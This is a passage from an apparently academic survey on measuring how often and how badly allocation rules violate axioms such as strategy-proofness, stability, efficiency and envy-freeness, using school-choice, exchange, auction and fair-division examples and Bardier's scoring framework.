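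Bonkoungou and Nesterov propose asking which schools each student could ever enter through a profitable lie. By this standard, the new rule is better in all 62 cases. They illustrate this with a simplified Chicago in which each of ten schools has 400 seats. Under immediate acceptance, only the 400 students with the highest scores can never gain by lying. Under the serial dictatorship with four choices, this is true of the top 1,600, because the students ranked above any one of them cannot fill all four schools on that student's list. With six choices, it is true of the top 2,400. If there are 10,000 applicants, the share who can never gain by lying rises from 4 to 16 to 24 per cent. This gives officials a better idea of who benefits from each reform, but it doesn't estimate how often the other students could gain.

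### Large markets and strong preferences

Comparing rules by inclusion can make a rule look bad even when its violations hardly ever occur. In 1998, the programme that matches new doctors with American hospitals adopted a version of deferred acceptance in which the doctors apply. Pathak and Sönmez prove that, among stable rules, this version is the most manipulable for hospitals. But when Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson ran simulations on the programme's data in 1999, they found, according to Bardier, that participants with a reason to lie became vanishingly rare as the market grew. The redesign therefore removed the doctors' incentive to lie and, in practice, left few hospitals with one.

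Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish turned this type of finding into an axiom. A rule is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for any positive tolerance ε, there is a market size beyond which no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying. The definition assumes that the other participants' reports are independent draws from one distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability, and that the participant knows the distribution but not the reports.

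Immediate acceptance fails this test. Suppose three students all prefer school a to b and b to c, each school has one seat, and a lottery sets the priorities. Let a be worth 1 to a student, b worth *v* and c worth 0. If everyone is honest, each student has an equal chance of each school, for an expected value of (1 + *v*)/3. A student who ranks b first while the others are honest is certain to get it, so lying is better if *v* is above ½. The odds are almost the same with 3,000 students, 1,000 seats per school and nearly everyone ranking the schools the same way, so the gain from lying doesn't disappear.

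A large district whose rule is strategy-proof in the large could justifiably tell families that honesty is close to optimal. But this criterion cannot distinguish Chicago's old and new rules, because limiting the list to four choices can make lying worthwhile in a market of any size. Pathak and Sönmez give this as a reason to compare rules by inclusion instead.

Timo Mennle and Sven Seuken's *partial strategy-proofness* measures how much a student's values for different schools must differ for honesty to be optimal. Each school's value is measured by how much it exceeds the value of the student's worst school. For a number *r* between 0 and 1, a rule is *r*-partially strategy-proof if honesty is optimal, whatever others report, for every student who values each school at no more than *r* times the next better one. The largest such *r* is the rule's degree of strategy-proofness, and *r* =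 1 corresponds to ordinary strategy-proofness.

In the example with three schools, honesty is optimal only if *v* is at most ½, so the degree cannot be higher than ½. With four schools, the degree for immediate acceptance drops to zero. Suppose student 1 truly ranks the schools a, b, c, d, two others rank a first and c second, and the fourth ranks b first. If student 1 ranks truthfully and loses the lottery for a, the student applies next to b, which is already full, while c goes to someone else. Listing c second leaves the chance of a unchanged and adds a one-in-three chance of c instead of d. This lie helps regardless of how strong the student's preferences are. A version of the rule in which students skip full schools would remove the reason for this lie.

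A district could use a positive degree to advise families, for example by telling them that ranking schools honestly is safe if they like each school at least twice as much as the next. But few parents could judge whether they meet this condition.

### Violations in district data

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues applied three rules to real applications from New Orleans and Boston. Their serial dictatorship orders students by lottery and ignores school priorities. An "instance" is one student's justified envy of one other student. The figures are averages per grade over 100 lotteries.

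| | New Orleans: top trading cycles | Serial dictatorship | Deferred acceptance | Boston: top trading cycles | Serial dictatorship | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,196 | 1,196 | 1,196 | 1,893 | 1,893 | 1,893 |
| Got first choice | 772 | 777 | 762 | 1,240 | 1,236 | 1,227 |
| Had justified envy | 158 | 213 | 0 | 129 | 280 | 0 |
| Instances of justified envy | 1,111 | 6,546 | 0 | 768 | 3,650 | 0 |

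In New Orleans, top trading cycles gives ten more students their first choice than deferred acceptance does, but 13 per cent of students have justified envy. In Boston, it gives 13 more students their first choice, and 7 per cent of students have justified envy. On these figures, few districts would choose top trading cycles over deferred acceptance. New Orleans used it in 2012 but abandoned it after a year, partly because officials found it hard to explain how it handled priorities. Compared with the serial dictatorship, top trading cycles reduces the number of students with justified envy in New Orleans by a quarter, but the number of instances of justified envy by five sixths.

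The inefficiency of deferred acceptance also varies greatly with the setting. *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2009 study that found about 2 per cent of students in New York's high school match could have moved to a school they preferred without harming anyone. But the paper proves that in large random markets almost every student could do so, and nearly all at the same time.

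Their proof draws an arrow from each student to everyone whose place that student envies. A student can improve without harming others exactly when they belong to a cycle of arrows. In the three-student instance, 1 and 2 envy each other, so they can swap, but nobody envies 3, so 3 is in no cycle. In a random market, students typically make many applications before a school keeps them, which creates so many arrows that a single connected set of cycles includes almost everyone.

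The theorem assumes independent, uniformly random preferences and priorities. Ortega and colleagues extend it to some correlated preferences, and their simulations support it when priorities are mildly or moderately correlated. The theorem's "almost every" also describes a limit, which the market approaches slowly. With *n* students and *n* schools, a student makes about ln *n* applications, and roughly one student in ln *n* gets their first choice and so cannot improve. That is one in seven with 1,000 students and one in fourteen with a million. A district should therefore count the possible swaps in its own data, which requires only the submitted rankings and the assignment.

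Some trades violate no real priority. If school a had ranked students 2 and 3 equally and a lottery had put 3 first, students 1 and 2 could trade and override only the lottery. *Stable improvement cycles* carry out such trades until none remain. The resulting rule is not strategy-proof, but the survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reports an argument by Aytek Erdil and Haluk Ergin that the gains from lying are limited, because for any school a student might get by lying, the student has some chance of getting a better one by being honest.

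### Which violations matter

For other swaps, a district must decide whose priority it may override. *Justifiable Priority Violations* (2026) argues that a student has grounds for complaint only if they could have gained from some improvement on deferred acceptance but did not gain from the chosen one. In the three-student instance, student 3 gets c under deferred acceptance and under every improvement on it, so the swap between 1 and 2 would be acceptable. This argument is convincing if priorities exist to secure places for students, but less so if the law treats priorities as rights that nobody may override without consent.

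*Very Justified Envy* (2026) instead measures the size of a violation, counting envy only if the envious student's priority is higher by a large enough margin. Student 3 ranks just one place above student 2 at school a, so tolerating a one-place difference would permit the swap. But tolerating limited violations is usually not enough to make efficiency and fairness compatible.

The choice of improvement over deferred acceptance can affect how many students benefit. Knipe and Ortega (2025), in *Improvable Students in School Choice*, constructed cases where efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance helps only two of *n* students, although up to *n* − 1 could benefit. In large random markets, however, all efficient improvements help almost the same students. None of these improvements helps students whom deferred acceptance leaves unassigned or places at their last choice. In Budapest's data,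 the adjustment improved the average placement but left the worst-placed student at their 13th choice.

Districts may also relax stability for reasons unrelated to students' rankings, such as transport. *Should We Relax Stability in Matching Markets?* (2025) counts *blocking pairs*, each consisting of a student and a school to which that student has a justified claim. In its school-choice data, allowing 0.7 per cent of the 95,076 possible pairs to be blocking could cut average travel by 5 per cent, and allowing 3 per cent could cut it by 10 per cent. Allowing 3.6 per cent could instead place 200 more students without any extra travel. That is about 3,400 blocking pairs, or 17 for each additional student placed.

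All these counts take the submitted rankings as true. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) compared three rules using both participants' true preferences and the rankings they submitted. One was the *rank-minimising* rule, which minimises the sum of the ranks of students' assigned schools. *Improving Efficiency and Equality in School Choice* (Ortega and Klein, 2022) had found it significantly more efficient and equal than deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. In the experiment, this rule gave students better-ranked schools than deferred acceptance did, but 51 per cent had justified envy. The efficiency-adjusted rule left 29 per cent with justified envy, and its gains over deferred acceptance were small and uncertain.

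Deferred acceptance never produced an efficient assignment in the experiment, and 14 per cent of students had justified envy under it. Judged by the submitted rankings, that figure would have been zero, as the theory guarantees. The envy arose because some parents misreported their preferences, even though they could not gain by doing so.

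## Dividing and exchanging goods: the size of a violation instead of its frequency

When students are matched to schools, a student who gains by lying about their preferences gets a school at least one place higher in their true ranking. When people trade goods that can be divided into any amount, a lie might gain someone a tiny quantity or nearly all of the goods. Economists who study such trades have therefore mostly measured how large a violation is instead of how often it occurs.

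Suppose Ann owns 10 kg of apples and Ben owns 10 kg of pears. Ann values a kilo of pears as much as two kilos of apples, and Ben values a kilo of apples as much as two kilos of pears. They want a rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and *individually rational*, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept their own goods. Swapping everything is efficient and makes both better off.

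But Ann can do better by claiming that a kilo of apples is worth almost two kilos of pears to her. Her 10 kg of apples then count as almost 20 kg of pears. Ben still seems to value apples slightly more than she does, so an efficient rule can't leave Ann with apples while Ben has pears. So that she doesn't appear to lose from the trade, the rule must give her all 10 kg of pears and nearly 5 kg of apples. If the rule picks a different efficient outcome when both are honest, one of them does no better than in the full swap and can gain at least as much from the same type of lie.

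Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no rule for two people and two goods has all three properties. Shigehiro Serizawa and John Weymark showed in 2003 that an efficient and strategy-proof rule cannot guarantee everyone even a small minimum amount. When there are two people whose exchange rates between goods are constant, as in the example, such a rule must always give one person everything.

### What a small allowance makes possible

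*Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation* (Schummer, 1999 working paper, published in 2004) assumes that people who have little to gain by lying will not bother. They may find it too much effort to learn others' preferences or work out the best lie, or they may value honesty. A rule is *(ε₁, ε₂)-strategy-proof* if an extra ε₁ of the first good or an extra ε₂ of the second would always make a person at least as well off as any lie would. Schummer measured gains in goods because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

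Suppose nobody owns the 10 kg of apples and 10 kg of pears, and the allowance is 1 kg of apples and no pears. The following efficient rule favours Ann but gives Ben something.

- If Ben values apples relative to pears at least as much as Ann does, he gets 2 kg of apples.
- Otherwise, he gets as many pears as Ann would give up for 1 kg of apples. If she values a kilo of apples at 5 kg of pears, he gets 5 kg. If she values it at 10 kg or more, he gets all the pears and perhaps some apples.

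Neither person can gain more than the equivalent of 1 kg of apples by lying. Schummer proved that no efficient rule is better for the disadvantaged person when the allowance is in apples alone and is less than a fifth of the stock. That person never gets more apples than twice the allowance, and the other always gets the rest.

Ben's average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the entire stock), is about 0.18 if all exchange rates are equally likely in Schummer's parametrisation. With an allowance of 1 kg in either good, another rule raises the average to 0.34. Under exact strategy-proofness, it would be zero.

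Schummer emphasises that the range of possible outcomes jumps as soon as any allowance is made. Even with an allowance of one gram, Ben gets all the pears at some preference profiles, but such profiles become rarer as the allowance shrinks. He gets all the pears in about 9 per cent of cases with an allowance of 1 kg, and in about 1 per cent with 100 g. By Schummer's formula, his average satisfaction then falls to 0.03. A tiny allowance therefore removes the impossibility in principle but does little for Ben in a typical case.

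It does not help if people can insist on keeping their own goods. In the opening example, Ann's lie gained her nearly 5 kg of apples, which are worth nearly 2.5 kg of pears to her. An allowance that is the same for both goods must therefore be at least 2.5 kg, a quarter of the stock, before any efficient and individually rational rule can meet it.

### Weakened axioms that still conflict

*Impossibility Results for Parametrized Notions of Efficiency and Strategy-proofness in Exchange Economies* (Cho 2013) also requires individual rationality but uses a relative measure. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of an axiom, from no requirement at 0 to the full axiom at 1. For efficiency, δ limits the distance between an outcome and the nearest efficient one. For strategy-proofness, it limits the distance between the bundle a person gets by lying and the nearest bundle they like no better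 than the one they get by being honest. Both distances are expressed as a share of the greatest possible distance.

Cho proved that, with two people, weakening either axiom alone does not remove the conflict for any δ above zero. The case where both are weakened at once remains open. Cho doubts the answer would mean much, because small changes in how one measures the weakening could change it.

The proof for weakened efficiency uses a doubling argument. If the rule must always produce at least a little trade, each person can get all the benefit of a small trade by misreporting. The rule can give both of them that much only by doubling the amount traded. The same argument then applies to the larger trade, and so on until the rule would have to trade more than exists. A rule that never allows trade avoids this problem, but it satisfies efficiency only at δ = 0.

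Ann and Ben's example is enough for weakened strategy-proofness if their tastes are more extreme. If the exchange rates are ten to one instead of two to one, Ann's lie gets her all the pears and nearly 9 kg of apples, about 90 per cent of the most she could gain beyond the full swap. At a hundred to one, the figure is 99 per cent. But those apples are worth only about 0.9 kg of pears to her at ten to one, and 0.1 kg at a hundred to one. As tastes become more extreme, the violation therefore approaches the maximum on Cho's scale but shrinks on Schummer's, where a gain is small if it is small when measured in either good. Cho concedes that distance is a coarse measure of welfare, but shows that the theorems hold for a wide class of other measures.

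Axioms can also remain in conflict while the harm from the conflict becomes small. Hervé Moulin and William Thomson proved in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988) that no rule can be efficient, give everyone a share they like at least as much as an equal split, and satisfy *resource monotonicity*, which requires that nobody lose when there is more to divide.

Suppose Ann wants only pears, and Ben wants apples and pears only in pairs of one each. If there are 2 apples and 10 pears, Ben can use at most 2 pears, so an efficient rule gives Ann at least 8. If there are 6 apples instead, an equal split would give Ben 3 apples and 5 pears, enough for three pairs. A rule that leaves no one worse off than an equal split must therefore give him at least 3 pears. Ann then gets at most 7, fewer than before, although there is more to divide.

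According to Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules*, the conflict remains even if the rule guarantees each person only the equivalent of ε per cent of the total, however small ε is. It disappears only at ε = 0, when a rule may give someone nothing. But suppose the number of apples rises from almost none to 10. Ann then loses about 5 pears if the rule guarantees an equal split, but need lose only about 0.1 if it guarantees 1 per cent.

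The smaller ε is, the closer preferences must be to Ben's strict pairing for the known proofs to work. If people are willing enough to substitute one good for another and want more of each good as they get richer, a competitive market that starts from equal shares satisfies all three axioms.

### Regret in auctions designed by neural networks

Auction designers measure the same idea in money. A bidder's *regret* is the most they could have gained by bidding dishonestly, given everyone else's bids. In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out which strategy-proof auction of a single item earns the most revenue, but nobody knows the answer even for two items and two bidders. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to design such auctions. The first, RegretNet, maximises average revenue with a penalty for average regret, so its auctions are only approximately strategy-proof.

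Measuring regret requires finding the best lie. With ten items and a thousand possible values for each, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible bids. The networks' designers started from random bids and improved them step by step. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the best lie about each item separately and starts its search from those lies. The table gives its results for three bidders and ten items, where each bidder's value for each item is random between 0 and 1.

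| Network | Reported regret | Regret after the better search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's true regret is about 70 times the small figure reported, because its designers started each search for profitable lies from a single random bid. Its reported revenue was 11 per cent higher than the others', but that assumes honest bids, so bidders who found these lies might wipe out the advantage. Any reported regret is only a lower bound, because a better search could find a more profitable lie.

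Some violations can also be large even when the average is small. Mean regret would be 0.0016 if every bidder could gain 0.0016, but also if one in 500 could gain 0.8 and the rest nothing. Schummer objects to tolerating a small chance of a very large gain, because this requires assuming that participants know no more about one another than the designer thinks they do. A bidder who learns the others' bids will know when the large gain is available.

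Some recent networks aim for exact strategy-proofness instead. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) applies RegretNet to single-item auctions with a maximum regret of 0.0001, then discards its payment network and keeps only the part that decides who wins. Computer verification showed that all the resulting auctions were exactly strategy-proof. Another approach offers each bidder a menu of bundles at prices that their own bid cannot affect, so they have no reason to lie about which bundle they prefer. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) describes an extension of these menus to auctions with very many possible combinations of items.

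### How many items make envy avoidable

When two siblings have one toy to divide, no rule can prevent envy. An allocation is *envy-free* if everyone likes their own bundle at least as much as anyone else's. *The Computational Rise and Fall of Fairness* (Dickerson, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) began the study of how likely such an allocation is to exist when items are indivisible and people's values for them are random.

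With two people, an envy-free allocation exists unless, however the items are split into two piles, both people prefer the same pile. The table shows the probability if each person's value for each item is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values.

| Items for two people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An envy-free allocation exists | 0% | 50% | 67% | 90% |

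When two people share two items, each must get one, so they can avoid envy only if they have different favourites. The same condition makes envy almost certain in larger groups with one item per person. If ten people share ten items, the probability that all ten have different favourites is 0.04 per cent.

In *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division*, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2020) answered many of the remaining questions about large groups. The next table shows how many items *n* people need for the probability of success to approach 100 per cent as *n* grows.

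| Goal | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Envy-free, number of items divisible by *n* | 2*n* |
| Envy-free, number of items not close to a multiple of *n* | Order *n* log *n* / log log *n* |
| Envy-free by giving each item to whoever values it most | Order *n* log *n* |
| Everyone values their bundle at 1/*n* of the total or more | *n*, if the average value of an item is at most ½ |
| Envy-free, one item each and the rest left over | About 2.72*n* |

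Whether the items divide evenly among the people matters because if 1,000 people share 2,500 items, someone with two items must like them at least as much as someone else's three. The second threshold is not much higher than the first. Ignoring a constant factor, it is about 3*n* for a thousand people and 4.6*n* for a million. Letting people take turns picking their favourite remaining item is enough to achieve this threshold.

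These results assume that an item is worth the same to a person whatever else they get. Manurangsi (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations*, dropped that assumption. Each person may value bundles in any way, but which items play which roles in their valuation is random. For any fixed number of people, an envy-free allocation almost certainly exists once there are enough items, provided the number of items is divisible by the number of people.

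This may take far more items than before. If 23 people each care about only one favourite item, two will share a favourite slightly more than half the time even with 368 items, as with shared birthdays. The number of items must therefore grow at least in proportion to the square of the number of people. Manurangsi's proof requires vastly more, about 10⁴⁹² items to guarantee even a 50 per cent chance for three people, though Manurangsi did not try to optimise the bound.

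All these models also assume that tastes are independent. Siblings who both want the same toy are much harder to satisfy.

### Which measure to use

Schummer's measure is in kilos, auction regret is in money, and σ_IIA in voting counts swaps in a ranking. Bardier prefers probabilities because such measures have no common unit. But a probability counts an envious person who is a cent short the same as one who gets nothing.

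Schummer's rule shows how much information a frequency count can lose. With an allowance of 100 g of apples, Ann or Ben can gain by lying at about 61 per cent of preference profiles. With an allowance of 1 g, the figure is still about 61 per cent, although no lie is then worth more than a gram of apples. Judged only by frequency, the rule looks badly flawed however small the possible gains, while always giving Ann everything looks perfect because nobody can gain by lying.

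A designer can combine the two approaches by choosing a tolerance and calculating how often a violation exceeds it. With the 100 g allowance, lying can gain someone more than the equivalent of 50 g of apples at about 52 per cent of profiles, but never more than 100 g. This fits Bardier's framework, since "nobody gains more than 50 g by lying" is itself an axiom and has a probability. The designer must still choose a separate tolerance for each axiom, which means deciding how many grams of apples matter as much as a given amount of envy.

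## Scoring a rule on several axioms at once

Deferred acceptance always produces a stable assignment of students to schools, and top trading cycles always produces an efficient one. A district that knows how often deferred acceptance is inefficient and how often top trading cycles is unstable must still weigh one failure against the other. Bardier proposes a score based on how often a rule satisfies each combination of axioms and how much the designer values that combination.

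### The table of probabilities

Three axioms form seven combinations: three single axioms, three pairs and the full set. The first row below, from one of Bardier's examples, gives the probability that a rule satisfies at least the axioms named. The second row gives the probability that it satisfies those axioms and violates the rest.

| Axioms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All three |
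|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least these hold | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Exactly these hold | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The second row follows from the first by subtraction, starting with the largest combination. Axioms 1 and 2 hold together with probability 0.70. In 0.25 of cases axiom 3 holds as well, which leaves 0.45 for axioms 1 and 2 alone. In general, if *p(T)* is the first-row figure for a combination *T*, the probability that exactly the axioms in *S* hold is

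exact(*S*) = sum of (−1)^(|*T*| − |*S*|) × *p(T)*, over every combination *T* that contains *S*

where |*S*| is the number of axioms in *S*. Mathematicians call this a Möbius transform. For axiom 2 it gives 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.05. The second row adds up to 1, so this rule never violates all three axioms at once.

Adding an axiom to a combination cannot raise the probability that all its axioms hold, and cannot lower it by more than the probability that the new axiom fails. A table of this kind can satisfy both bounds even though no rule could produce it. Suppose each axiom holds with probability 0.7, each pair also holds with probability 0.7, and all three hold with probability 0.4. The last figure is within the bounds, because adding a third axiom to a pair can lower the probability by up to 0.3. However, axioms 1 and 2 hold together with the same probability as each holds individually,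 so they must hold at the same instances, apart from a set with probability zero. The same is true of axioms 2 and 3, so the probability that all three hold must be 0.7.

The error shows up in the subtraction, which gives "exactly axiom 1" a probability of 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.4 = −0.3. By Bardier's characterisation, a table is possible if and only if none of the exact probabilities is negative and they sum to at most 1. Any remainder is the probability that every axiom fails.

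Bardier made this mistake in *Non Binary Social Choice*, an earlier workshop paper that imposed only the two bounds and used this same impossible table to compare two scoring methods. Researchers who test all the axioms on the same sample of instances will never produce such a table, but someone who combines figures from separate studies might.

### Axioms that compare instances

Bardier puts punctual and relational axioms in one table by letting *K* be the largest number of instances that any of the axioms involves. A researcher then draws lists of *K* instances from a probability distribution over such lists, and checks each axiom on as many instances from each list as the axiom involves. The degree to which a rule satisfies a set of axioms is the probability that the rule passes all the checks on a randomly drawn list.

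The workshop paper drew the instances in a list independently, so most lists would satisfy a relational axiom vacuously. The 2025 paper solves that problem by allowing any distribution over lists, but the researcher must then choose one. The next table shows how that choice affects the earlier example of plurality with three voters, three options and alphabetical tie-breaking. Plurality meets the Condorcet criterion at 192 of the 216 profiles, or 88.9 per cent, whichever method the researcher uses.

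| What the researcher draws | Strategy-proofness holds | Both axioms hold |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent profiles | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| A profile, and the same profile with one random false ballot | 97.0% | 88.1% |
| A profile, and all 15 profiles that one false ballot could produce | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The third method fits the definition because an axiom may compare any fixed number of instances, here 16. Plurality's main weakness is the Condorcet criterion under the first two methods and strategy-proofness under the third.

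The researcher must also decide which instance in the list to use for a punctual axiom. The table checks the Condorcet criterion on the voters' true preferences. If the researcher checks it on the ballots cast instead, the joint figure in the second row falls from 88.1 to 85.9 per cent. It falls because every successful lie in this election gives some option two of the three first places, so the false ballots always satisfy the criterion. The cases that violate strategy-proofness then no longer overlap with those that violate the Condorcet criterion.

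A few axioms do not fit the definition. The requirement that every option can win, for example, concerns the whole rule rather than a fixed number of instances. Bardier suggests recording such an axiom as satisfied with probability 0 or 1.

### The value of each combination

The designer assigns a numerical value to every combination of axioms. The only restriction is that adding an axiom never lowers the value. Such a function is called a *capacity*.

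Capacities allow the value of an axiom to depend on which others hold. Efficiency and strategy-proofness are *complements* if satisfying both is worth more than the sum of their separate values. This is plausible, since if people lie, an outcome that is efficient for their reported preferences may be inefficient for their true ones. Two fairness axioms may be *substitutes*, worth less together than that sum. Bardier's example is envy-freeness and egalitarian equivalence. Egalitarian equivalence requires that everyone be indifferent between their own bundle and one common reference bundle.

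A rule's score is the value of each combination multiplied by the probability that exactly those axioms hold, added up over all combinations. In other words, it is the average value of the axioms that hold at a random instance. If a combination is worth the number of axioms in it, the rule in the first table scores

1 × (0 + 0.05 + 0.20) + 2 × (0.45 + 0 + 0.05) + 3 × 0.25 = 2.0.

If a combination is worth the square of that number, which makes the axioms complements, the score is

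1 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 9 × 0.25 = 4.5.

Scores on different scales are not comparable, but the effect of the choice of values can be seen with a hypothetical second rule that always satisfies axioms 1 and 2 and never satisfies axiom 3.

| Value of satisfying *k* axioms | Rule in the first table | Rule that always satisfies axioms 1 and 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| *k*² (complements) | 4.5 | 4.0 |
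| √*k* (substitutes) | 1.39 | 1.41 |

The rules tie if the designer only counts axioms. A designer who regards the axioms as complements should prefer the first rule, because it sometimes satisfies all three. One who regards them as substitutes should prefer the second, because it is steadier. The probabilities are the same in every row, so the ranking depends only on how the designer thinks the axioms interact.

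Caiata and colleagues counted axioms when they measured committee rules by an average violation rate over 13 axioms. With that valuation, the score is the sum of the single-axiom probabilities, here 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 2.0, and the average violation rate is (3 − 2.0)/3, or 33 per cent. A capacity can correct the repeated counting in their average, for example by giving the core and justified representation together no more value than the core alone.

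### Why the plain weighted sum fails

Multiplying each figure in the first row by the value of its combination and adding the results can count the same instance more than once. With each combination worth its number of axioms, the sum is 5.25, although even a perfect rule should score only 3. An instance where all three axioms hold contributes to all seven entries in the row, so it adds 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 = 12 to the sum instead of 3. An instance where exactly two hold adds 4 instead of 2.

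This double counting can reverse a ranking. Suppose one rule satisfies all three axioms half the time and none otherwise, while another always satisfies exactly two. The first satisfies 1.5 axioms on average and the second satisfies 2, so a designer who only counts axioms should prefer the second. But the plain sum ranks the first higher, with a score of 6 against 4.

The workshop paper's score for complementary axioms removed only part of the double counting. Bardier took each combination's first-row figure and subtracted the largest figure for any bigger combination containing it. In the first table, this gives axiom 2 a weight of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, twice what it should be, because the instances where exactly axioms 2 and 3 hold are still included. The weights then add up to 1.05.

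Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper shows that the new score is the only one that meets two conditions.

- **Expected valuation.** Suppose a rule satisfies all the axioms in one combination with probability λ and otherwise satisfies none. Its score must be λ times the value of that combination.
- **Same contribution, same impact.** Suppose two rules have the same probability of satisfying exactly the axioms in a given combination. If the designer changes the value of that combination alone, both scores must change by the same amount.

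The theorem also assumes that the score is zero when every combination has zero value, and that it changes continuously with the values.

To prove this, suppose a rule satisfies exactly axioms 1 and 2 with probability 0.45, and the value of that pair rises by 0.1. By the second condition, the rule's score must rise as much as that of a simpler rule that satisfies exactly this pair with probability 0.45 and otherwise satisfies no axiom. By the first condition, that rise is 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. The same reasoning applies to every combination, so the score is the sum of each combination's value times the probability that the rule satisfies exactly that combination, plus a constant. The constant is zero because the score is zero when all values are zero.

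The argument changes one value at a time, which is always possible only if every added axiom strictly raises the value. Continuity has the technical role of extending the result to valuations where some axioms add nothing, including the one that assigns zero to everything.

Bardier shows that neither condition is redundant. Taking the largest product of a value and its first-row probability meets only the first condition, while squaring the exact probabilities meets only the second.

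A researcher could compute the same score without the theorem by recording which axioms hold at each sampled instance and averaging the values. The theorem is useful because it rules out alternatives that look equally reasonable. The first condition is its weaker point, because it makes a rise in probability from 50 to 51 per cent worth as much as a rise from 99 to 100.

### Who supplies the values

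In Bardier's scenario, a policy maker asks researchers to estimate the probabilities, and the researchers ask the policy maker how important each combination is. The answers must be numerical values rather than a ranking, because the score depends on how much better one combination is than another. Three axioms require seven values, and the 13 committee axioms would require 8,191.

A designer can reduce the work by giving each axiom a value and each pair an adjustment for how the two interact, which takes 91 numbers for 13 axioms. Researchers then need only the probabilities for single axioms and pairs, because larger combinations cancel out of the formula. Valuing a combination at the square of its size is a special case, in which each axiom has a value of 1 and each pair adds 2. In the first table, this gives 2.0 + 2 × (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.30) = 4.5, as before.

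The people affected may value the axioms differently, which is a harder problem. Families with high priority at popular schools have more reason to care about stability than other families. The framework takes a single valuation as given, and combining several people's valuations into one is itself a problem of economic design.

### Sharing out the failures

The rule in the first table satisfies all three axioms with probability 0.25, so it violates at least one with probability 0.75. Bardier also measures how much each axiom contributes to this 0.75, using the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide the gains or costs of cooperation among the members of a group.

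The calculation adds the axioms one at a time and assigns each the drop it causes in the probability that all the axioms added so far hold. In the order 1, 2, 3, the probability falls from 1 to 0.70, stays at 0.70, then falls to 0.25. The drops depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages each axiom's drop over all six orders.

| Order | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |
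| 1, 3, 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | **0.175** | **0.100** | **0.475** |

The averages add up to 0.75. For *J* axioms, the share of axiom *a* is

share(*a*) = sum of [|*S*|! (*J* − |*S*| − 1)! / *J*!] × [*p(S)* − *p(S with a)*], over every combination *S* without *a*

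where *S* may be empty and *p* of the empty combination is 1. The fraction in the first brackets is the probability that the axioms in *S*, and no others, come before *a* in a random order.

Bardier proves that a quicker method is to divide the probability of each outcome equally among the axioms that fail in it. Only axiom 3 fails with probability 0.45, so it gets all 0.45. Only axiom 1 fails with probability 0.05, so it gets all 0.05. Axioms 1 and 2 both fail, and axiom 3 holds, with probability 0.20, so axioms 1 and 2 get 0.10 each. Axioms 1 and 3 both fail, and axiom 2 holds, with probability 0.05, so axioms 1 and 3 get 0.025 each. The totals for axioms 1, 2 and 3 are again 0.175, 0.100 and 0.475.

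By Theorem 2, this is the only measure that meets three conditions. The shares add up to the total probability of failure. Renaming the axioms doesn't change their shares. An axiom has the same share in two tables if adding it to any given set of the other axioms lowers the probability that all are satisfied by the same amount in both tables.

Peyton Young proved a similar theorem for cooperative games in 1985, but his proof uses games that don't correspond to any possible table of probabilities. For example, one of them would require two axioms to each always hold but never hold together. Bardier therefore had to build the proof using only possible tables.

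The best-known alternative, the *Banzhaf measure*, gives every combination *S* the same weight. It produces the same three shares here only because this rule never violates all three axioms at once. With three axioms, the Banzhaf shares include only three quarters of the probability that all three fail, so they don't generally add up to the total.

Bardier calls the shares a measure of incompatibility, but they also include failures that don't come from conflict between axioms. Suppose two axioms each hold with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Each gets a share of 0.375, although neither makes the other harder to satisfy. If they can never hold together, the shares rise only to 0.5. The shares also depend on the rule. They attribute the conflict between efficiency and stability entirely to efficiency under deferred acceptance, and entirely to stability under top trading cycles.

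For punctual axioms, Bardier suggests another type of table that avoids both problems. Each entry is the probability that some outcome satisfies all the axioms in the combination, whether or not a given rule selects it. An efficient assignment of students always exists, and so does a stable one. In the market with three students and three schools, an assignment with both properties exists at 208 of the 216 profiles, so the degree of incompatibility is 3.7 per cent. The Shapley shares add no information here, because two axioms that can always be satisfied separately get half each.

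### Several candidate distributions

All these scores assume a single distribution over instances, but a designer may regard several as plausible. Suppose three rules have the following hypothetical scores under three distributions.

| Rule | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| G | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| H | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Bardier lists several ways to compare them.

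| Criterion | One rule ranks at least as high as another if | Result |
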